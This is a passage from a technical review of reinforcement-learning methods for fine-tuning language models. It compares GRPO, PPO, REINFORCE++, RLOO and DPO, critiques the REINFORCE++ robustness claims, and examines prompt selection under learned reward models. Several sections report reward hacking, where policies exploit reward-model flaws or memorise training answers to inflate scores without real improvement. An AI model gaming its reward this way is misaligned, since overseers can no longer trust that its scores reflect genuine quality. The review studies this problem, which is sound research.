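The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, so the Qwen result does not show that GRPO in general hardly needs a reward. Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's behavior before training. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, although it cannot run the code, and its answers with code are more often right. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even under spurious rewards.

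A random reward is independent of the answer, so on average it should not push the policy in any direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the push they observed to clipping, a safeguard that GRPO inherits from PPO. Both algorithms can take several steps on one batch of answers, so a token's probability can change after the policy writes the answer. Once the probability has grown by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. It also removes the incentive to lower a probability that has already dropped by more than that fraction.

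Under random rewards, clipping pulls tokens back towards their earlier probability. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, a fifth above where it started, updates can only lower it, or raise it if it has fallen past the lower limit. A token that started above 83% can never reach the upper limit, because its probability cannot exceed 100%, so it gets the upward correction but never the downward one. The policy therefore drifts towards its most common behaviour, which happens to be useful in the case of Qwen2.5-Math. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the benefit of random rewards disappeared.

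Later work found another reason to distrust the Qwen results. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. It could not do this on newer problems. When they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards may have helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

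Memorisation may not fully explain the benefit of spurious rewards. *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirms that clipping under random rewards makes a policy more confident, but finds that added confidence is not enough to improve it. The paper proposes an explanation for how spurious rewards could help even without contaminated test questions. Under each explanation, the benefit comes from something already in the model, so it varies with the model family.

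These findings weaken much of the evidence that RLVR is robust to reward errors. If a Qwen2.5 model improves by 21 points when trained with random rewards, its improvement under slightly faulty rewards is weak evidence that the algorithm handles the faults well. A random-reward control, ideally with a second model family, shows how much of the gain depends on the reward signal.

The clipping effect may matter less in RLHF. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs with learned rewards, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved PPO. A learned reward model also systematically scores some kinds of responses higher than others, which would probably outweigh such a small drift from clipping.

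### What the designs reveal about algorithms

Nearly all of these experiments test a single algorithm with different rewards. Malik and colleagues and Fang and colleagues used PPO, while Wang and colleagues, Jian and colleagues, and Shao and colleagues used GRPO. Comparing results across studies is unsafe because the policies, prompts, tests and reward models also differ. PPO's flat results in the RewardBench 2 runs are therefore not evidence that it is more robust than GRPO, even though GRPO showed larger differences between two reward models in Jian and colleagues' runs.

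Ahmadian and colleagues' main comparison has the opposite design. Within each column, all the algorithms that train on scored answers use the same reward model, and the reward model changes between columns. The figures are the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer, on a summarisation dataset and a dialogue dataset.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
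|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, four answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO led in every column, followed by RAFT. DPO moved from last place to third. PPO trailed RLOO by 10.3 points in one setting and 32.1 in another, but each column changes the policy or the dataset along with the reward model, so the difference may not reflect high sensitivity to the reward model. In the last column, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, so that run may have failed because of tuning.

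It is especially unsettled whether PPO or DPO performs better. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO did. In Malik and colleagues' runs, PPO matched the published DPO model when the reward model suited the policy, but fell well behind it otherwise. A ranking of the two algorithms based on one reward model can therefore reverse with a different one.

Separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward model requires training several algorithms on each of several reward models, with the same starting policy and prompts, and tuning each combination. Razin and colleagues came closest by running RLOO and GRPO on four public reward models, but their runs were short and did not include PPO or REINFORCE++. Of the other experiments in this section, only the noise experiment with RLOO and RAFT changes the reward by a known amount for two algorithms.

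## The REINFORCE++ experiments and the claim of robustness

*REINFORCE++* explicitly claimed robustness, while most comparisons leave the question open. In 2025, its subtitle was "An Efficient RLHF Algorithm with Robustness to Both Prompt and Reward Models", and the abstract claimed "robust performance across various reward models without requiring prompt set truncation", where truncation means removing whole prompts from the training set. According to the paper, GRPO, RLOO and ReMax overfit easy training prompts and are prone to reward hacking, so developers who use them have to curate a prompt set for each task.

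### How the claim came and went

The first version of the REINFORCE++ paper, posted in January 2025, had the subtitle "A Simple and Efficient Approach for Aligning Large Language Models" and stressed simplicity, stable training and less computation than PPO. A revision later that year added the robustness claim. By the end of 2025 the subtitle had changed again, to "Stabilizing Critic-Free Policy Optimization with Global Advantage Normalization", where "global" means batch-wide. The new title and abstract no longer mentioned robustness to reward models or doing without prompt trimming.

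Other wording became more careful too. The robustness version calls batch-wide normalisation unbiased, while the later text of *REINFORCE++* calls it "effectively unbiased", with a bias that vanishes as the batch grows. The later text also assigns plain REINFORCE++ to general RLHF and the group-baseline variant to complex reasoning and agents. It still says the method prevents overfitting when training data are scarce. Because dropping a phrase does not retract the claim, the claim has to be judged on the experiments.

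The argument for robustness starts from two differences between RLHF and textbook reinforcement learning. A textbook agent is trained and tested in the same environment, with the true reward. A language model is trained on one set of prompts and used on others, and its reward only approximates quality. An accurate baseline for each training prompt helps the policy find the highest-scoring answer to that prompt, but this can do harm if the score is flawed or the prompt is unrepresentative.

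According to the paper, sampling several answers to each prompt makes this worse because the batch then covers fewer prompts. PPO supposedly avoids the problem because its critic keeps learning across prompts.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the batch mean may prevent overfitting only by slowing learning. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so replacing a per-prompt mean with a batch mean mostly makes the updates noisier and learning slower. If slower learning prevents the overfitting, a GRPO user could get the same protection by stopping earlier or raising the KL penalty. A fair test would therefore compare the methods at the same distance from the starting model.

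### One learned reward model and 20,000 prompts

The only RLHF experiment in *REINFORCE++* uses a single Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on about 700,000 preference pairs from public datasets. The team trained an instruction-tuned policy on 20,000 prompts with five algorithms, then tested it on Arena-Hard and on four maths and coding benchmarks that they treated as out-of-distribution.

| Method | Arena-Hard | Tokens per answer | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of last four |
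|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 95.83 | 68.80 | 82.71 | 82.20 | 82.39 |
| REINFORCE++ | 46.7 | 832 | 96.21 | 75.20 | 85.98 | 84.39 | 85.45 |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | 44.2 | 834 | 95.98 | 72.40 | 78.66 | 85.45 | 83.12 |
| GRPO | 46.8 | 860 | 96.21 | 73.80 | 80.49 | 83.33 | 83.46 |
| RLOO | 44.6 | 866 | 96.44 | 72.40 | 79.27 | 82.54 | 82.67 |
| ReMax | 45.1 | 805 | 96.59 | 75.40 | 78.66 | 82.54 | 83.30 |

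The paper lists ReMax's average as 84.05, but the four scores beside it average 83.30, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong.

On Arena-Hard, GRPO and REINFORCE++ tie. All five methods score within 2.6 points of each other, and the benchmark has only 500 prompts, so sampling error alone could produce gaps of a point or two. The paper breaks the tie by dividing each score by the average answer length, which gives REINFORCE++ 0.0561 and GRPO 0.0544, but ReMax gets 0.0560, almost the same as REINFORCE++. The measure is also poor, because a much worse policy that scored 30 with 400-token answers would get 0.075 and rank above all five.

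REINFORCE++ leads GRPO by 2 points on the out-of-distribution average, but about 70% of that lead comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the gap of 5.5 points amounts to nine problems. ReMax did slightly better than REINFORCE++ on both maths benchmarks, and the group-baseline variant did better on MBPP. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds, so readers can't tell how often a second run would reverse a nine-problem gap.

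Every method except plain REINFORCE++ scored lower on HumanEval than the starting model. The group-baseline variant lost 4 points, as much as any method, and also came last on Arena-Hard. It shares its batch-wide divisor with plain REINFORCE++, so it should have done better than GRPO if that divisor protected the policy. ReMax, which trains on a single answer per prompt but subtracts a prompt-specific baseline, also lost 4 points on HumanEval. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the per-prompt baseline causes the losses, as the paper argues, rather than the normalisation. But each method was run only once, so the results justify further experiments and little more.

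In the training curves, GRPO's reward is higher than that of REINFORCE++ throughout, and its KL divergence rises much faster. *REINFORCE++* interprets this as reward hacking. The tie on Arena-Hard gives that interpretation some support, because GRPO's higher reward didn't lead to higher quality there. But a policy that learns faster also earns more reward and moves further from its starting point. The KL penalty also restrains GRPO less on prompts whose responses get nearly equal scores. The paper doesn't report a GRPO run with a larger penalty, stopped at the same divergence as REINFORCE++, which would have separated hacking from speed.

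### Thirty problems, logic puzzles and tool use

The remaining experiments use checkable rewards. In one, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested it on the 2025 problems.

| Method | AIME 2024 (training) | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| REINFORCE++ | 71.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 |

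The policy trained with GRPO had memorised the training answers. Its responses averaged 30 tokens, too few to work through a competition problem, compared with 425 for the policy trained with REINFORCE++. On 15 randomly chosen training problems, GRPO reached full accuracy within a few steps, while REINFORCE++ typically took 10 to 20.

Some of the test figures are odd. If 2.5% of attempts succeed, the expected share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts is at most 33%, so the reported 40% would require some luck. With 30 problems, a single evaluation over 16 attempts can only produce multiples of 3.3%, so the reported 0.4% is impossible unless the team averaged several evaluations or used another measure. The gap between the methods is too wide for these oddities to explain. More important, the table has no row for the untrained model, so 2.5% on new problems might be an improvement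 or a decline.

GRPO may memorise faster partly because it normalises advantages per prompt. Suppose that 70% of all answers in the batch are correct, but one hard problem has only one correct answer out of eight. With rewards of +1 and −1, the advantage of that correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by 3.0 under per-prompt normalisation and by 2.2 under batch-wide normalisation. GRPO therefore reinforces correct answers to the last unsolved problems more strongly. When the training set has 30 problems and the answers are whole numbers below 1,000, the quickest way to solve those problems is to memorise their answers. With tens of thousands of problems, the stronger reinforcement might be useful. The experiment is good evidence about tiny training sets, but few developers use them.

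It also bears on the paper's explanation. According to the later text, REINFORCE++ also used several answers per prompt in the reasoning experiments. If so, the difference between one answer and several cannot explain GRPO's overfitting in this test, and the cause must be how the two algorithms compute advantages or apply the KL penalty.

REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7 on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The lead is larger than in the RLHF experiment, and *REINFORCE++* emphasises the harder puzzles. Again there are no repeated runs.

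The tool-use experiment is the one most often cited for agents. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve maths problems using Python code and tested it on five competition sets, averaging scores over 32 attempts at each problem. The group-baseline variant averaged 24.10 across the sets, GRPO 22.58 and PPO 21.85. The paper says the variant "consistently outperforms both GRPO and PPO across all benchmarks", but GRPO was ahead on AIME 2024, by 31.66 to 30.83. As with HumanEval, one benchmark, here AIME 2025, accounts for about 70% of the variant's lead over GRPO. The variant scored 27.18 on it and GRPO 21.87, while the other four gaps were all below 1.3 points.

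The team left plain REINFORCE++ out of this comparison because they found that subtracting the group mean was crucial for stable training when a large share of answers were completely wrong. This finding is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that per-prompt baselines are unnecessary and encourage overfitting. It suggests that the better baseline depends on the prompts, which is a form of sensitivity to the prompt set.

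In the tool-use experiment, where a REINFORCE++ variant beat both GRPO and PPO, all three runs also used dynamic filtering, which drops prompts during training if their sampled responses all receive the same reward.

### Testing the claim against the evidence

Showing robustness across reward models would require results from several of them. *REINFORCE++* uses one learned reward model and several programs that check answers. The experiments with the learned model also differ from those with the programs in policy, prompts, benchmarks and, in the tool-use case, the variant of the algorithm. Together they show that the method can work with both kinds of reward, but not how much its results change when only the reward model changes, or how the algorithms would rank under a second learned reward model.

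The paper recommends symmetric rewards, such as −1 and +1, for plain REINFORCE++, but says the group-baseline variant can also use 0 and 1. This advice implies that plain REINFORCE++ is sensitive to the choice of reward values. That is puzzling, because without a KL penalty, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation makes the two schemes identical. When the penalty is included in the reward, switching from 0/1 to −1/+1 halves the penalty's relative weight. If the choice matters in practice, the cause may be this change in weight or an implementation detail such as the clipping of extreme rewards.

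The claim about prompts has less evidence. No experiment trains the same algorithm on both a trimmed and an untrimmed prompt set. Testing the claim would require doing this for REINFORCE++ and for GRPO, and showing that trimming helps GRPO more. The 20,000 RLHF prompts were not a raw collection either, since the paper describes them as "carefully balanced" and drawn from diverse sources. PPO's critic is supposed to protect it from overfitting, but both RLHF result tables omit PPO, so that part of the argument is untested in the setting it was made for.

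The number of answers per prompt also confounds the RLHF comparison. In one pass through 20,000 prompts, plain REINFORCE++ learns from 20,000 answers, while a method that samples four answers per prompt learns from 80,000. An experimenter can match the number of answers or the number of passes, but not both, and either choice could shift the results by a point or two.

On untrimmed prompts, the formulas imply one advantage for the group-baseline variant, which is that its average update shrinks less when some prompts give no signal. Suppose only half the prompts in a batch produce mixed rewards. Under GRPO, the others contribute nothing, and the average update over the batch halves. Under the variant, the zero advantages also lower the batch-wide standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{0.5}$. Dividing by this smaller number enlarges the remaining advantages, so the average update shrinks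 only to 71%. In general, if a share $q$ of prompts gives a signal, the update scales with $q$ under GRPO and with $\sqrt q$ under the variant. The practical benefit is probably small, because the Adam optimiser cancels much of a steady change in scale. It also does not extend to the prompt-specific offsets of learned reward models, which put plain REINFORCE++ at a disadvantage.

### Independent tests of batch-wide normalisation

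The later version of *REINFORCE++* says several third-party systems validated its approach. The independent comparisons all use checkable or reference-based rewards, so they can test the normalisation but not robustness to learned preferences.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the largest of them. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems, with 48 prompts per batch and 16 answers to each, and tracked the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems. To each run they fitted the curve

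$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_C$ is the success rate after an amount of computing $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the computing needed for half the total gain, and $B$ the steepness of the rise. The curve makes it possible to tell a method that learns faster from one that ends up better.

Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by the per-prompt deviation, dividing by the batch-wide deviation and not dividing at all, and found that all three performed similarly. They chose the batch-wide version for their final recipe, ScaleRL, because they considered it theoretically sound and marginally better. They then ran ScaleRL for 16,000 GPU-hours and repeated the run with the per-prompt version. The two ceilings differed by no more than 0.02, the margin of error they had estimated from three identical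 runs. For comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of an earlier version of the recipe from 0.52 to 0.61.

All three versions subtract the per-prompt mean, so the experiment compares GRPO with the group-baseline variant of REINFORCE++ and does not test plain REINFORCE++. The held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so the test is a weak check on overfitting to a type of prompt.

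Khatri and colleagues report two other results that bear on the overfitting argument. They varied the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the number of answers per batch fixed, which cut the number of prompts in each batch to a quarter. The fitted ceilings ranged only from 0.585 to 0.610, and the lowest came from 8 answers per prompt, the setting with the most prompts. If several answers to one prompt caused serious overfitting, 32 should have done worse than 8. However, runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their held-out success rate was still rising, and larger batches avoided this. That resembles the overfitting the REINFORCE++ team worry about, although a larger batch contains more answers as well as more prompts.

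ScaleRL also trims its prompts. It leaves zero-variance prompts out of the loss and permanently drops any prompt that the policy has solved at least 90% of the time. In the first round of experiments, each filter raised the ceiling. Once the rest of the recipe was in place, putting the zero-variance prompts back changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, reaches much the same result on normalisation. It compares normalising within a minibatch, normalising within the answers to one prompt, and not normalising at all, and finds no significant difference in test performance or in how fast answers grew longer. The team chose minibatch normalisation because they found the argument about difficulty bias persuasive, not because they had measured a benefit.

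Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found clearer differences in *Part I*, a study of common training techniques that led to a recipe called LitePPO. They trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard maths problems and tested them on six maths benchmarks. Per-prompt normalisation was effective under every reward setting they tried, whereas batch-wide normalisation, which subtracts the batch mean as plain REINFORCE++ does, gave more stable improvement when the rewards had a larger scale. This is close to the reverse of the robustness claim, and it fits the REINFORCE++ team's advice to use rewards of −1 and +1.

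The effect of dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation also depended on how difficult the prompts were. On easy problems, nearly all the policy's answers soon earned the same reward, so the standard deviation fell sharply. If 98% of the answers in a batch are right and rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.14, and each wrong answer gets an advantage of −7. Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the division made training on easy problems more stable and improved results. It made little difference on hard problems, where rewards stayed varied. Developers who use batch-wide normalisation may therefore have a particular reason to remove easy prompts.

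The best combination in these experiments was a per-prompt mean with a batch-wide standard deviation, which is the group-baseline variant of REINFORCE++. LitePPO combines this variant with a loss averaged over tokens, and it beat GRPO and DAPO, a popular GRPO variant, on average across the six benchmarks. The shaded bands in the accuracy plots show how much each curve fluctuates during training, not how much repeated runs would differ. The study is also not fully independent, because one of its authors, Jian Hu, is the first author of the REINFORCE++ paper. Hu and another member of the REINFORCE++ team also worked on the earlier tool-use study that the paper cites as agreeing with its results.

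*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which the REINFORCE++ paper also cites, trains reasoning models to write shorter answers. Its recipe combines batch-wide normalisation with looser clipping, a simple penalty for answers that exceed a length limit, and dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts that give no signal. The success of the whole recipe shows that batch-wide normalisation works well with prompt filtering, but not that the normalisation makes filtering unnecessary.

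Results from 2026 lean towards no difference. Ge and colleagues found an advantage for per-prompt over batch-wide normalisation only in the smaller of their two models. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching the web, with three runs per setting. Removing both the per-prompt division and the length normalisation from GRPO did not clearly help. They did not test a batch-wide deviation, but their result makes it less likely that the per-prompt division does much harm.

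Replacing GRPO with RLOO did help in those experiments. Wan and colleagues attribute the gain to the timing of the updates. Their RLOO always learned from answers the current policy had just generated, while their GRPO reused answers from a slightly older policy. A comparison of two algorithms may therefore be wrong to attribute the whole difference to the advantage formula.

The choice of reward made a larger difference than the normalisation. With GRPO, Wan and colleagues first rewarded answers for sharing words with a reference answer, which can give a high score to a wrong answer that uses mostly the right words. Having a small language model judge whether the answer matched the reference worked much better. Replacing that judge with another inexpensive model made no clear difference.

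Wan and colleagues also compared RLOO's results before and after trimming the prompt set, a comparison missing from the REINFORCE++ paper. They started with 24,000 questions, removed those with faulty reference answers, and kept only questions that the initial policy answered correctly in a low to moderate share of 256 attempts. Training on the remaining 5,512 questions produced a better agent than training on the full set, which is consistent with the claim that RLOO benefits from a curated prompt set. It is still unknown whether REINFORCE++ would have benefited less, because nobody ran it on the same two sets.

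## Prompt selection when a learned reward model gives the scores

Wan and colleagues could trim their prompt set because they had reference answers to check against. Developers usually have no reference answers for open-ended requests, so they often select prompts by the reward model's scores. The reward model's errors then affect training twice, through the choice of prompts and through the rewards.

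*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the most detailed PPO experiment of this kind. A ByteDance team trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters on one million prompts, then collected five million more, mainly from open sources. On the team's first test set, the smaller model scored 37.7 overall whether it was trained on the original million prompts or all six million. In the six-million-prompt run, test scores peaked at about step 3,500 and then declined.

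### Why the extra prompts did not help

The team looked for the cause in the reward scores. Their generative reward model scored the policy's answer against a reference answer from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct solution. For other tasks, it was the best of several answers from the supervised fine-tuned model, as scored by a Bradley–Terry reward model.

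About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should mean that the policy's answers beat the references. The team read the answers and found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer. This reward hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

The 90% figure was implausible to begin with. The same paper finds that the RLHF policy only matched picking the best of five answers from the supervised fine-tuned model. Such a policy should beat a best-of-five reference about half the time.

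### Pre-PPO

The team's remedy, Pre-PPO, selects prompts before the main training run. The generative reward model scores the small model's answers to the new prompts. The team normalises these scores within each task domain, adds the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts (about 500,000) to the original million, and trains with PPO. To save computing, the team reuses the prompts selected with the small model for the large model.

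A low score suggests that the policy can still improve and has not yet learned to exploit errors in the reward model. In the full method, the team also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts alone, then gradually adding maths before using the whole mixture.

| Model and test set | Original million | Pre-PPO | Pre-PPO, maths and code first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25B, first test set | 37.7 | – | 38.8 |
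| 25B, harder test set | 23.9 | – | 25.1 |
| 150B, first test set | 49.7 | – | 50.8 |
| 150B, harder test set | 34.0 | 35.1 | 35.4 |

On the harder test set, prompt selection alone accounts for 1.1 points of the large model's 1.4-point gain. Going by the scores (some of the gains printed beside them don't match), selection added almost 3 points each in science and maths, in language processing and in out-of-distribution tasks. Instruction following and contextual understanding got slightly worse.

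Human evaluators gave the large model 67.6 with the full method and 64.4 without it (p = 0.01). They did not evaluate selection alone, so it is unclear how much of the 3.2-point gain came from selection. Of the five categories in this evaluation, only science and maths showed a statistically significant gain.

The timing supports the team's explanation, because reward hacking should do the most damage late in training. In the small model, Pre-PPO and the baseline performed about equally until step 2,000. Pre-PPO then kept improving until step 4,000, while the baseline levelled off.

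Keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. The team concludes that good prompts are scarce, but the larger selections also reduced the original prompts' share of the pool. If training draws evenly from the pool, new prompts make up a third of the training prompts at 10% and 71% at 50%. The paper doesn't include a run with a random 500,000 new prompts, which would have shown whether the low scores mattered or only the smaller number of new prompts.

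The prompts, models and test sets are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. The ByteDance team also used only PPO. Pre-PPO might well help GRPO and RLOO too, because they learn from score differences within a prompt, and an answer that exploits the reward model can outscore a better one. But this is a prediction from the formulas, and the ByteDance results don't show which algorithm needs prompt selection most.

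### How long each kind of reward kept working

The team also tracked when test scores stopped improving under each kind of reward.

| Reward | Test scores improved until |
|---|---|
| Program that checks the answer | End of training |
| Generative reward model with a correct solution | About step 2,800 |
| Bradley–Terry model, or generative model with a reference that the Bradley–Terry model chose | About step 2,100, then declined |

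The order is consistent with better-grounded rewards being harder to hack. But each kind of reward scored different tasks. For example, programs checked code, while the weakest rewards covered creative writing. Some of the difference may therefore come from the tasks. Training on the same tasks with each reward would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the task.

The team also sampled five answers to each prompt and measured the largest edit distance between any two, meaning how much text must change to turn one into the other. Scoring programs, and the generative reward model when given a correct solution, could distinguish answers that differed only slightly. Without a correct solution, the generative model gave clearly different scores only to answers that looked very different. On creative tasks, the policy therefore mostly learned coarse differences, and its answers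 became less varied. Pre-PPO slowed this loss of variety.

Selecting by low scores also removed useful prompts. Pre-PPO had dropped maths and logic prompts whose answers differed only in small ways, and restoring them slightly improved overall performance. The team infers that the harm came from creative writing and role play. Which prompts do harm depends on where the reward model is weak. A high score on a story may mean that the policy has exploited a flaw in the reward model, while a high score on a maths problem with a known solution usually means that the policy can solve it.

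### Selection for DPO points the other way

Several DPO studies found that removing low-scoring prompts improves training. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2025) introduced a filter called Rejecting Instruction Preferences. The policy writes 64 answers to each prompt (32 for the larger policy), and the ArmoRM reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected answers for DPO. The filter keeps a prompt if the rejected answer's score and length are both above the median and the score gap between the two answers is below the median.

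In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) ranked prompts by the average score of ten answers from the policy and kept the 30% with the highest averages. They treated a low average as a sign that the prompt is difficult for the policy.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) selected preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained DPO models on random halves of the data and measured each pair's loss under models that had not trained on it. A high loss means those models did not clearly prefer the chosen answer. They then trained on the half of the pairs with the lowest loss.

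The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Selection | Policy | Share kept | All data | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23% | 48.4 | 57.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 44% | 54.3 | 67.7 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 30% | 34.4 | 38.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 30% | 29.2 | 31.4 |
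| Gao and colleagues | Mistral 7B SFT | 50% | 15.1 | 27.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B SFT | 50% | 18.2 | 24.9 |

These gains are much larger than Pre-PPO's, but they do not show that DPO is more sensitive to prompts than PPO. AlpacaEval 2 tests chat answers, whereas ByteDance's tests cover a broad range of skills. Xiao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 to choose what share of prompts to keep. On Arena-Hard, their gains were only 1.3 and 1.9 points.

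The low-scoring prompts in the studies were probably of different kinds. Yu and colleagues used WildChat, a log of real chatbot conversations that includes nonsense and stray fragments of text. Two language models rated 22.9% of the unfiltered prompts very low quality, and the filter cut that share to 8.9%. The filter also removed every prompt the team had classed as unsafe, because refusals are short and score poorly. Much of the gain may therefore come from cleaning the data. The team did not test how filtering affected the models' safety.

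In the other two studies, the problem seems to be a mismatch between the data and the policy's ability. Xiao and colleagues found that training Tulu 3 8B SFT on the hardest quarter of prompts gave a win rate of 24.2, compared with 29.5 for the same number of easier prompts. With the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the win rate on the hardest quarter was only slightly lower, at 34.3 compared with 34.8. Gao and colleagues found that the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the damage, so mislabelling is unlikely to be the main cause. Gao and colleagues limit their claim to DPO.

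DPO might need easier prompts than PPO because it learns from a fixed pair of answers. If even the best sampled answer is poor, DPO still trains towards it, while PPO can still find better ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. But when Xiao and colleagues took the chosen answers to hard prompts from 20 samples, or from a 70-billion-parameter model, neither method beat ordinary training on the full dataset, so poor chosen answers are at most part of the explanation.

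It is also disputed whether the two answers in a pair should be far apart. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods seek the largest quality gap and others a small one. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues for small gaps from the DPO gradient, which gives each pair the weight

$$\sigma(-u_\theta), \qquad u_\theta = \beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]$$

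Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, because the policy and the reference model are identical before training. The weight falls to 0.38 when the policy separates the pair by $u_\theta = 0.5$, and to 0.05 at $u_\theta = 3$, after which the pair changes the policy little. The formula does not include the reward model's score gap, so the gap can affect the weight only through how quickly the policy learns to separate the pair.

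Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of prompts matters more than the gap. They narrowed the gap without removing any prompts by replacing the lowest-scoring answer with one at the 25th percentile. The win rate stayed at about 48%, whereas removing prompts raised it to 57.8%.

### Why a filter may not suit another reward model

A simple model shows how a filter's selection can depend on the reward model that produced the scores. Let a prompt's score be $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the true quality of the policy's answers and $e$ is the reward model's error. Suppose that $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed across prompts, each with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest-scoring 10% of prompts then average 2.48 below the mean, with quality and error each contributing half. On average, the policy answers these prompts badly and the reward model underrates its answers,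 so the policy is unlikely to have exploited the reward model's errors to inflate its scores on them.

If a developer trains on the same prompts with a second reward model whose errors are independent of the first's, the prompts are still hard, but the second model's average error on them is zero. The filter therefore protects against the second model's particular weaknesses no better than choosing prompts at random. If the two models share their errors, the filter protects as well with the second model as with the first. Real reward models probably fall somewhere between these cases, since many are trained on similar data.

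Yu and colleagues found that filtering prompts helped more when ArmoRM gave the scores than when a 405-billion-parameter language model did. With ArmoRM, filtering raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9.4 points and its Arena-Hard score by 5.2. With the language model, the gains were 4.2 and 1.4. On a dataset with human ratings, their best filter used only the length of the rejected answer, not the ratings.

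The cut-offs do not transfer either. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reused the filter with another reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and kept the length cut-off of 1,878, but changed the minimum score for rejected answers from 0.126 to −1 and the largest permitted gap from 0.042 to 1. Percentiles would correct for differences in scale, but not for the offsets between prompts, which Bradley–Terry training does not determine.

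In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether those offsets carry useful information. They used six open reward models to pick the top 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts. Human raters had given the selected answers an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This does not change the ranking within any prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered the selection's average rating by 0.07 to 0.33. The offsets therefore partly reflect real quality, even though the training loss does not require it.

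The same result means two reward models can agree on every comparison within a prompt and still select very different data. In another test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. The version without the target ranked answers within prompts slightly more accurately, at 76.1% against 75.3%, but selected lower-rated answers overall. A developer choosing a reward model for filtering therefore can't rely on its accuracy on pairs. The study did not train policies on the selected answers, so it does not show how much the difference matters for RLHF.

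Some evidence suggests that filters transfer between reward models. Xiao and colleagues report that prompt difficulty ratings were similar across reward models with different training data and loss functions, and that their selection method also worked with other reward models. But the models may make the same mistakes about difficulty, and similar ratings do not show that the same prompts lead to reward hacking. Filters also transfer fairly well between policies. When Yu and colleagues selected prompts for the 70-billion-parameter model using the 8-billion-parameter model's answers, the win rate was 64.5, compared with 67.7 using the larger model's own answers and 54.3 without filtering.

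The ByteDance team and Yu and colleagues each selected prompts with the scorer that also supplied rewards or preference labels for training. The direct test would be to select prompts with one reward model and train against another.

### One reward model and three prompt sources

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent example of prompts that do not suit a reward model. The team, at Amazon, trained a 106-billion-parameter model and used GRPO with a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, in the last stage. They considered prompts from three public preference datasets and first scored the answers already in each dataset.

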